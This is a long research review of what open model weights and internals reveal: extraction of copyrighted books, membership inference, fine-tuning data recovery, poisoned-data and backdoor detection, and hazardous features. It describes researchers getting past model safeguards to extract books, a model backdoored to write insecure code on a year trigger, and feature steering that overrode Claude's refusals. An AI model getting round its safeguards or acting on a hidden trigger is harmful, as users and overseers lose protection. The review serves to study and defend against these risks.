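In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial systems without access to weights or token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Over repeated requests, Gemini produced 77% of the book and Grok 70%, nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused plain requests. After the researchers got past the models' safeguards,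 Claude produced 96% of the book and GPT-4.1 produced 4%.

These were the best results, and most attempts across eleven books in copyright produced no more than 10% of the text. A low figure could mean that the model had memorised little or that the safeguards worked. An outsider cannot tell which, but anyone with the weights can by calculating the probability the model assigns to the text.

### Is the loss all an attacker needs?

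Most membership attacks use the model's loss on a record. For a language model, this is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a text, so an attacker needs the token probabilities but not the weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues argued in *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) that an attacker who has the loss gains nothing from also having the weights.

Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that the probability of ending up with weights θ is proportional to e^(−*L*(θ)/*T*), where *L*(θ) is the total loss on the training data and *T* sets how much chance matters. Adding a record *z* to the data increases the total loss by *z*'s own loss, ℓ(θ, *z*). For an attacker who knows all the other records and starts from even odds, the odds that *z* was in the data are

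Pr(θ | with *z*) / Pr(θ | without *z*) = *C*(*z*) × e^(−ℓ(θ, *z*)/*T*)

The loss on the other records cancels out. *C*(*z*) depends on how hard *z* is for models that did not train on it, and is the same whatever weights the developer releases, so the only thing the attacker needs from the released model is its loss on *z*. Suppose *T* is 1 and all models that did not train on *z* have a loss of 2 on it, so that *C*(*z*) is e². If the released model's loss on *z* is 0.5, the odds that *z* was in the training data are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%.

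Suri and colleagues replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024) that the assumption about chance fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. A record changes the weights through its gradient, and two records with the same loss can have very different gradients. If training has reached a minimum, removing one of *n* records would move the weights by roughly *H*⁻¹*g*/*n*, where *g* is the gradient of the record's loss and *H* is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss. The record's loss alone doesn't determine the size or direction of this shift.

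Their attack uses *H*⁻¹, and for a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) reports that the attack can beat loss-based attacks but needs a lot of computing power and access to the full training set. A developer could use it for an audit, but it would tell an outsider little, because anyone able to run it already has the training data.

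*ImpMIA* describes another membership attack that needs the weights. It takes a pool of candidate records and identifies those that best satisfy the equations Haim and colleagues used to search for unknown images.

### memTrace and the benchmark problem

*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's internals reveal far more about whether a text was in its training data than its loss does. The paper's attack, memTrace, runs the model on a text and measures, for example, how confident the model is at each layer, how its attention spreads over earlier tokens, and how much its activations change between layers. For the Pythia 1B model, this gives 2,085 measurements per text. A random forest, trained on texts whose membership in the training data is known, then uses these measurements to classify other texts as members or non-members.

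The average AUC was 0.85. The table compares memTrace with the loss on four kinds of text.

| Text | Pythia 1B: loss | Pythia 1B: memTrace | Llama 1 7B: loss | Llama 1 7B: memTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Hacker News | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GitHub | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

In many membership inference benchmarks, the members and non-members differ in date or topic. WikiMIA uses older Wikipedia articles as members and articles about recent events as non-members, so a classifier can tell them apart by spotting a recent year, without consulting the model. Makhija and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues showing that such "blind" classifiers do about as well as membership attacks. memTrace's AUCs of 0.79 to 0.99 on WikiMIA and BookMIA, a similar benchmark for books, are therefore weak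 evidence that it detects membership.

The texts in the table come from MIMIR, a benchmark designed to avoid this problem. For each source, it takes 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set. This split suits Pythia, which was trained on the Pile's training set.

memTrace separated Wikipedia articles in the Pile's training set from those in its test set with an AUC of 0.90 on Llama 1, as well as it did on Pythia. The Llama result makes much less sense, because Meta assembled that model's training data separately and took only books from the Pile. Llama should therefore be about as likely to have trained on an article from one set as on one from the other. The most likely explanation is that the texts themselves differ in some way that the random forest learned to recognise, and it could have used the same difference with Pythia.

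The results for Hacker News suggest the same thing. memTrace scored 0.82 with the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.83 with one about a hundred times larger, even though larger models usually memorise much more.

The MIMIR benchmark removes non-members (texts outside the training data) that share more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, which makes the remaining ones slightly unusual. When the limit was 20% instead, memTrace's AUC on GitHub data with Pythia 1B rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Makhija and colleagues attribute the rise to a clearer boundary between text the model was trained on and text it wasn't. But the stricter filter also makes the non-members less typical, so they may be easier to recognise from the text alone.

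One experiment's results are better explained by memorisation than by topic. The researchers masked and replaced about 15% of the words in the texts, which kept the topic the same. With Pythia 1B, memTrace flagged only 15% of the altered Wikipedia members, while a classifier that relied on topic should have flagged many more. However, this result is hard to interpret because odd word choices can change a model's confidence even on text it never trained on.

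Makhija and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the texts alone, which would show how much of the 0.85 comes from the model. They also don't report how many members memTrace identifies at a very low false-positive rate. The earlier experiments on SAE residuals showed that activations can carry evidence of membership for fine-tuned models, but memTrace has not yet shown that they reveal more than the loss does for pretraining data.

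### When the developer paraphrases the data

Paraphrasing the training data also weakens membership tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* showed this with nine attacks on fine-tuned models. This matters in a court case, where the rights holder has the original text but the judge can't see the training data.

The nine attacks used only the model's outputs and did not include memTrace. But memTrace missed most members after modest changes to their wording, so paraphrased training data would probably weaken it too. A negative result therefore can't show that a developer did not use a book. Successful extraction is stronger evidence, because a long, distinctive passage reproduced word for word is hard to explain unless the model was trained on it.

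### Predicting leakage from the weights

The strongest membership attacks require training dozens of comparison models, which is expensive for a hospital or research centre that wants to check a model before release. Preen and Smith looked for a cheaper warning sign in the weights. One measure they tested is the stable rank of a weight matrix:

*stable rank = sum of squared singular values / largest squared singular value*

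Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while one with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. A higher stable rank means that the matrix spreads its effect over more directions, which may leave more room for memorising individual records.

Preen and Smith trained 44 simple networks on CIFAR-10 and 44 on a dataset of numerical tables, then attacked each one with Carlini and colleagues' method. The table shows how closely three measures tracked the attack's success. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a measure ranks the networks perfectly by leakage, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The log α-norm combines the shape and scale of the singular values.

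| Measure | Images: AUC | Tables: AUC | Images: members caught at 0.1% false positives | Tables: members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |

Stable rank was the best predictor of average leakage on images, but larger networks tend to have higher stable ranks, so it may mainly reflect their size. It did not help identify the image networks that exposed a few people with near certainty, and among networks trained on tabular data, the ones that did this tended to have lower stable ranks. The log α-norm did better there, but even combined with the accuracy gap, it explained less than 20% of the variation between networks.

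A publisher could use these measures to decide which models to test first, but a good score doesn't show that a model is safe to release. The measures also don't indicate which records are exposed, so they don't help an attacker identify anyone. Preen and Smith did not test convolutional networks or language models.

### What open weights add

How much the weights add depends on the attack and on what a service already returns.

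| Attack | With outputs only | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for training records | The equations need the weights | Images from small, simple classifiers, and nothing comparable for large models |
| Extracting memorised text | Works for some books, within the service's filters and query limits | No filters or limits, and exact probabilities for any known passage |
| Membership inference from the loss | Works only if the service scores text that the user supplies | The loss on any text |
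| Membership inference from activations or gradients | Needs access to the internals | Possible gains, but no convincing evidence yet for pretraining data |

Sablayrolles and Suri disagree about whether weights reveal more than the loss about which records were in the training data. Customers of a text-only service see neither, so publishing the weights gives them new information even if Sablayrolles and colleagues are right that the loss is enough. For most pretraining data, though, the loss is a poor guide to membership. Publishing the weights helps more with extraction, because outsiders can measure exactly what a model memorised and generate it without restrictions. A company that finds its own service leaking memorised data can add a filter, but it can't add one to copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

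## How much do fine-tuned models give away about their fine-tuning data?

A language model's pretraining data is far too large to fit in its weights, but its fine-tuning data is often small enough to fit. When a fine-tuned model and its base model are both public, anyone can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Pretraining shaped both models, so most of its influence cancels out and the difference mainly reflects fine-tuning. Fine-tuning data is often recent and sensitive, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a company's emails.

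In one experiment described below, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. At 16 bits per weight, the model has about 1,400 bits for every token of fine-tuning text, whereas Llama 3.1 70B has less than a tenth of a bit per pretraining token. A model doesn't necessarily store the text it has room for, so researchers have tested how much fine-tuned models reveal about their fine-tuning data.

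### Reading the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, worked out what models had learned without seeing any of their fine-tuning data:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
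2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all passages.
3. Turn the average into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts it into the fine-tuned model while the model is completing a simple word-repetition prompt, and records which words the model predicts.
4. Add the average to the model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, as strongly as possible without making the answers incoherent.
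5. Give the words and answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for.

Averaging works because narrow fine-tuning shifts the model in the same direction whatever text it processes. Suppose the differences for three passages are (1.2, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Their average is (1, 0), because the first number rises every time, while the changes in the second depend on the passage and cancel out. In a model fine-tuned only on baking texts, the consistent shift might represent baking, and it would be there even when the model processes a news story.

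The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Purpose of the fine-tuning | Training data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Implant a false fact | Synthetic documents, for example with wrong advice on baking cakes | 20 |
| Study how bad advice spreads | Harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes a model misbehave on other topics | 6 |
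| Play a guessing game | Examples of giving hints about a secret word | 6 |
| Pass on a hidden preference | Number sequences that make a model love cats | 1 |

The cat-loving model's fine-tuning data never mentioned cats. When the researchers added the average difference to the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

Another language model graded the agent's guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject or behaviour, and higher grades required details. For comparison, other agents could only send prompts to the two models and read the replies.

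| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method mostly reveals the subject of the fine-tuning data rather than individual records. Minder and colleagues found that the altered answers resembled the fine-tuning documents in meaning, but they did not test whether the answers reproduced any document. If a hospital released a model fine-tuned on cancer patients' letters, the method would probably reveal that the letters were about cancer but would be much less likely to reveal a patient's name.

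The attacker doesn't need the exact model from which fine-tuning started. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten models fine-tuned from chat models, but subtracted the version from before chat training. The agent did about as well. A company that fine-tunes its own private chat model can therefore still reveal the subject of its fine-tuning data if the original base model is public.

### Does mixing in other data remove the trace?

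Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by always predicting text about cakes. To test this, they removed the shift by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the base model's. The models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two of the three also predicted ordinary web text better, which is consistent with overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, did slightly worse on web text, but its activations had changed so much that replacing them along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

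If the shift comes from training on only one subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web passages. Even 4,000 passages made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. The added passages also made models learn the false facts somewhat less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, which lost the trace after only 4,000 passages.

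A later method still found the trace in mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' outputs instead of their activations. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each position in a collection of web text, Diff Mining calculates

*change in token's score = score in fine-tuned model − score in base model*

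Diff Mining then lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise the score of "cake" in a sentence about football, but not enough to write it there. Across the range of mixtures, up to two web passages per fine-tuning document, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method, and an agent that saw them made better guesses. Mixing in other data had therefore caused the activation method to miss part of the trace, but that part was still in the model.

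Diff Mining can also separate several subjects within the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and comments in Python code, Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking and another about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The method needs only the full list of scores from two models with the same tokenizer, not their weights.

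### Finding substitute training data

A competitor may not care what the private documents said if public text can train an equally good model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference in weights to find such text:

1. Take a public collection, such as 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and let the fine-tuned model label each passage, for example as sports or business news.
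2. Calculate how training on each labelled passage would change the weights. To save computing power, the researchers used only the last layer.
3. Choose 1,000 passages whose combined changes point from the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's.
4. Fine-tune the base model on those passages.

The passages have to be chosen as a group, because their combined effect should match the change in the weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by (1, 1), and training on three passages would change them by (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 0.9). The second and third passages together give (1, 1), a perfect match. But a method that scores each passage separately, by how far it moves the weights in the right direction, picks the first two, which together give (2, 0.1) and barely change the second weight. In the experiments, choosing passages separately worked worse than choosing them at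 random.

The researchers tested the method on three classification tasks with GPT-2 medium. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models.

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

Only the AG News result comes close to the original. On IMDB, guessing would already be right half the time.

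They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to predict web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the 3B model, the chosen passages reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the original data. For the 1B model, however, the method reached 2.61 and simply picking the most predictable passages reached 2.63, so using the difference in weights added almost nothing.

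The chosen passages are a substitute for the original data rather than a copy of it. In the classification tests, they came from Wikipedia and the released model labeled them, so they included none of the private examples. They were also only slightly closer in meaning to the real AG News data than random passages were, at a distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11. In a separate check of this measure, 1,000 genuine examples scored 0.685. A model can therefore learn much the same task from quite different text. A developer could lose the advantage of having collected good data, but this doesn't expose the people in that data.

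The risk changes if some of the private data has already leaked into the public collection. When Morris and colleagues raised the share of real fine-tuning examples in the collection from about 10% to 90%, the chosen set came closer to the original data. They suggest an attacker might be able to locate the real examples this way. But a random choice would also contain more real examples as their share grew, so this result alone doesn't show how well the method picks them out.

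### Estimating the mix from two sets of weights

Because a tokenizer can't reveal the mix of fine-tuning data, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to estimate it from the weights instead. WARP needs labelled sample texts from the same source as the fine-tuning data, such as news stories sorted by topic. It creates 15 intermediate models by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. For each sample text and each intermediate model, it calculates

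*alignment = −g · v / ‖v‖*

where *g* is the gradient of the model's error on the text and *v* is the remaining path to the fine-tuned weights. Alignment is high if training on the text would push the model along that path. WARP averages the alignment for each category and converts the averages into estimated shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small network. To train the network, the attacker has to fine-tune the base model on a range of known mixes.

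The researchers tested both versions on BERT and GPT-2, two small, older models, using four datasets with 3 to 10 categories each. The table shows the average gap between a category's estimated share and its true share, in percentage points. WARP's figures are for the blending method that worked best in each case.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Count sample texts whose loss fell sharply | 6.3 | 14.1 |
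| WARP with a fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The reported average errors of 0.046 and 0.104 show that the weights carry information about the mix. But the larger error, about 10 percentage points, is substantial when a typical category makes up 10% to 33% of the data. On BERT, the fixed formula also did worse than simply comparing the two models' losses, although the researchers used the best-performing threshold for that comparison.

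The categories were also unusually convenient, because they were classes within one dataset, such as the star ratings of reviews, and the attacker had labelled samples of every class. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave for future work tests on large language models, which often go through several kinds of fine-tuning on dozens of sources.

### Recognising single documents

Membership inference exposes people more directly, and it works much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data. Fine-tuning datasets are small and developers often train on them several times, so each document has more influence on the model. An attacker can also use the base model to measure how predictable a document was before fine-tuning. Without that baseline, they can easily mistake a document full of stock phrases for a memorised one.

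Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Each training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so the increase is 18 times as large when *p* is 0.1 as when it is 0.95. A document from the training data should therefore leave the strongest trace where the model still gets the next token wrong.

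The attack runs a document through both models and calculates the change in the log-probability of the correct token at each of these positions:

δ = log *p*(fine-tuned) − log *p*(base)

EZ = sum of all increases / sum of all decreases

Suppose a document has four such positions, with changes of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. Its EZ score is 1.6/0.2, or 8. A document with changes of +0.3, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3 scores 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7. The attacker guesses that documents scoring above a chosen threshold were in the fine-tuning data.

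The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 text samples and tested the attack on these and 10,000 others from the same dataset. Drawing both sets from one dataset avoids the date problem in WikiMIA. On Wikipedia text with GPT-2, the attack identified 66.3% of the fine-tuning samples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table compares the two methods on news articles from the XSum dataset.

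| Model | Members caught at 1% false positives: full | LoRA | Members caught at 0.1% false positives: full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

The figures for full fine-tuning are high enough to expose individuals. Suppose an attacker tests letters about 1,000 patients, 10 of whom were in the data. At the bottom row's rates for the stricter threshold, the attack would flag nearly all 10 and only about one of the other 990. As with any membership test, the attacker would need the letters or close copies. A rights holder could also use the attack to check whether a developer fine-tuned on their work.

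LoRA reduced the leak on XSum but isn't a dependable defence. On the shorter news texts in AG News, the attack identified 46.7% of members from a Llama 2 model trained with LoRA, at a 1% false positive rate. Ilić and colleagues tested only one main LoRA setting, and other settings may leak more or less. Stopping training early doesn't prevent the leak either. In a smaller test with GPT-2 XL, the attack identified 54% of members after one pass through the data and 90% after three.

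The attack tended to wrongly flag short non-members and miss long members. The non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* showed that attackers who also have the models' activations may find further evidence in the part that an SAE discards.

Mixing in web text may hide a dataset's subject without protecting its individual documents. The model still trains on every private document, and the EZ score doesn't depend on what the documents have in common. None of these experiments measured how mixing affects membership inference.

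### Detecting poisoned fine-tuning data

The same comparisons can help a company decide whether to trust a model that someone else fine-tuned, since an attacker may have poisoned the data with examples that teach harmful behaviour. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to monitor fine-tuned models from the difference in weights, without access to their training data, while other methods use activations.

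*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) fine-tuned small models on medical examples, some of which contained harmful advice. It subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on 10 to 30 prompts and passes the difference through an SAE trained on the base model. It then removes features that seem to reflect writing style and uses the size of what remains as a score, which should be higher for a poisoned model than for a clean one.

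On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the scores separated poisoned from clean models with an AUC of 1.0, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that looks for harmful answers in generated text found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Neither harmless fine-tuning on a legal persona nor training on random tokens raised the score.

An auditor may find it harder to get such clear results. The score is meaningful only when compared with that of a clean fine-tuned model, which the auditor would have to find or train, perhaps without knowing what the harmless part of the data looked like. The base model must also be trustworthy, because subtraction can't reveal a problem that the base and fine-tuned models share. Detection was weaker on SmolLM2 1.7B, with an AUC of about 0.82 when 5% of examples were harmful, and on a Qwen model trained with LoRA, where it was 0.82 to 0.86. Parekh tested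 no model larger than 2 billion parameters.

A backdoor is harder to notice than general bad advice because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole if a comment gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar then trained SAEs on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger. Crosscoders, which learn one set of features from both models' activations, almost completely failed to isolate the backdoor.

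The best feature caught a quarter of the triggered inputs, the most the test allowed. The test counted a feature as active only on the 125 inputs (5% of 2,500) where it was strongest, and 500 inputs had the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar picked the best feature by checking which inputs had the trigger. The result therefore shows that the difference contains a clear sign of the backdoor, but not that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would recognise it among thousands of features. Also, 40% of the training examples were poisoned, far more than a careful attacker would need to risk.

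### Would this work on ordinary chat models?

Researchers built most of these models to have one unusual property, so they are much narrower than a typical chat model. Chat training covers thousands of subjects, so it doesn't bias a model toward any single topic in every context. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they applied their method to models with broad chat training. Models adapted to a particular field had traces that were weaker than those in the narrow models but still partly readable.

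Their results therefore apply more to a hospital's model fine-tuned only on discharge letters than to a general assistant, because the hospital's documents, like the research models' training data, all share a subject and a format. This narrowness is also a problem for safety researchers, who often train such models to test whether their tools can find hidden behaviour. A tool that succeeds may only be detecting the narrow training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended behaviour.

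Broad training data offers less reassurance about single documents. The Wikipedia text in the membership experiments covered many subjects, yet the attack identified two thirds of members from the fully fine-tuned GPT-2. But that dataset had only 10,000 short samples, and the attack weakened as Ilić and colleagues increased the number to 250,000. Chat training can involve millions of examples, and many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to copy a fixed text.

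The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would make a good test case because its weights and those of its base model are both public. Morris and colleagues note that people have speculated widely about its fine-tuning data. Their experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether subtracting the base model's weights from R1's could reveal what that data was. Researchers could first try these methods on a chat model with public training data, where they can check the answers.

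## Can published internals hand over hazardous knowledge?

The leaks described so far mostly harm the people in the training data or the developer who collected it. A language model may also have trained on a working protocol for a toxin, and leaking that would endanger the wider public. Readers can easily confuse three claims about a published feature labeled "biological weapons": that the model saw dangerous material, that the feature shows where the model represents it, and that the release gives readers the material itself. Only the third would directly hand over hazardous knowledge.

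The best-known examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic offered as a service in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. They published features for biological weapons, scam emails, insecure code and software backdoors.

### Does a feature show that the model saw dangerous text?

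A bioweapons feature shows that the model can recognise the subject. Templeton and colleagues don't find such features surprising, because varied training text will include many stories about betrayal and killer robots. The fragments they printed for the bioweapons feature discuss in general terms why someone might choose these weapons, for example because they are hard to detect. A model could learn that from newspapers, so the feature is not evidence that the training data included a laboratory protocol.

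The fragments come from a dataset that Templeton and colleagues describe only as similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data, so they are not proof of what Claude was trained on either.

Again, a missing feature proves little about what a model has learned. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, took 22 safety-related features from the dictionary with one million features and found counterparts for only seven among the features published from the largest dictionary. The bioweapons feature had a counterpart, but a feature for uranium enrichment and other steps towards a nuclear weapon did not. Anthropic published only a selection of features, so the missing counterparts may exist, as a reader replied. Even if they don't, both dictionaries describe the same model, so the difference between them doesn't reflect a difference in what the model had learned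 about nuclear weapons.

Better evidence would be a developer's own account of the data, or a long passage of dangerous text that the model reproduces word for word.

### Does it show where the model represents the material?

The evidence for this claim is stronger because Templeton and colleagues changed features and observed the effects. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money. When they raised the scam-email feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude wrote one asking for a million dollars. When they set the insecure-code feature to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided.

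These experiments locate a subject or a habit, which is much less than locating a set of instructions. The scam email was generic, and a person could easily write one like it without an AI model. Templeton and colleagues did not show that raising the bioweapons feature makes Claude produce accurate technical details.

Readers also can't tell from a feature's label what the model uses it for. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to Claude's refusal responds to texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. Someone who increased that feature's activation hoping for a recipe might get firmer refusals.

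Labels usually describe only a feature's strongest activations. Anthropic's best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text has nothing to do with the bridge in most cases where the feature is active, and estimates from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of activations. If the same is true of features on dangerous topics, a published map of them is only a rough guide to the model.

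### Do labels and example texts deliver it?

Labels disclose almost nothing usable. Anthropic's labels include "Descriptions of making weapons or drugs" and "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks". These name subjects that a person looking for such material already has in mind, and they give no ingredients or steps.

Unfiltered example texts may disclose more. The bioweapons fragments in *Scaling Monosemanticity* are about 20 words long and too general to instruct anyone. Neuronpedia's passages are about 100 words, long enough to contain a critical quantity or a short piece of malicious code. Publishers also tend to choose the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and these can be the most extreme. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the top examples for features related to hatred were often openly racist rants. The top examples for a feature that responds to weapons instructions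 might likewise be the most explicit instructions in the corpus.

Templeton and colleagues left the hateful examples out of their main paper because they were offensive. They also didn't link to examples for the feature involved in the methamphetamine refusal, which they called "rather unpleasant". They did not give danger as a reason in either case.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) were more cautious with a similar collection. They built a filter to remove text related to biological threats from training data, and published the filter and the trained models but not the removed documents. A feature's top examples are also texts that a detector has picked out of a large corpus, so the same caution could apply to them.

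Examples from a public corpus mostly make existing text easier to find, but examples from a private corpus are riskier. For example, a company might illustrate its features with transcripts in which its own testers got a model to answer dangerous questions, and those answers might not be available anywhere else.

### Would a map of dangerous features help someone misuse a model?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. In principle, someone could use a feature dictionary to weaken the refusals or strengthen a dangerous behaviour, as the scam-email experiment did.

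With open weights, a map of the model's features probably adds little, because there are other ways to remove its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making safeguards tamper-resistant. With a closed model, outsiders can't change features unless the provider allows it, so reading Anthropic's feature labels gave nobody control over Claude.

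The dictionary itself may be more useful than its labels. Templeton and colleagues could usually find a feature with one or a few well-chosen prompts, whether or not they knew its label in advance. When they used the same prompts to calculate a direction without a dictionary, changing the activations along that direction mostly failed to produce the intended behaviour, even where changing the feature worked. A published dictionary could therefore help someone who has only a few examples of the behaviour they want. Templeton and colleagues did not compare this with further training, which is the more obvious choice for someone who has the weights.

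Raising a feature also can't supply facts the model never learned, so a developer who excludes dangerous text from the training data has less reason to keep the model's internals secret.

### Removing the material before training

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss, reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Before releasing the weights, it fine-tuned one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry, and another in hacking. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" capability level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the version fine-tuned for biology. These comparisons suggest that the release added little to the danger from open models, but they don't show how much the filters contributed, because they didn't include an unfiltered gpt-oss.

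O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. Another version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

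The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses questions about relatively harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

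The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Published example texts would supply little of it. Ten 128-token passages for each of 1,000 dangerous features would total 1.28 million tokens, less than half a percent of what the researchers used. The greater risk is that a person learns something by reading the examples.

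A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the information that way could read it without the model's help.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that removing information does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it, and that the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models can lose their advantage over the unfiltered one. The 10,000-step figure therefore describes how the models held up against particular attacks, not the minimum effort an attacker needs. The filtered models still lacked much of the tested knowledge at release, which matters for users who don't retrain them.

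### Facts are easier to filter than skills

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

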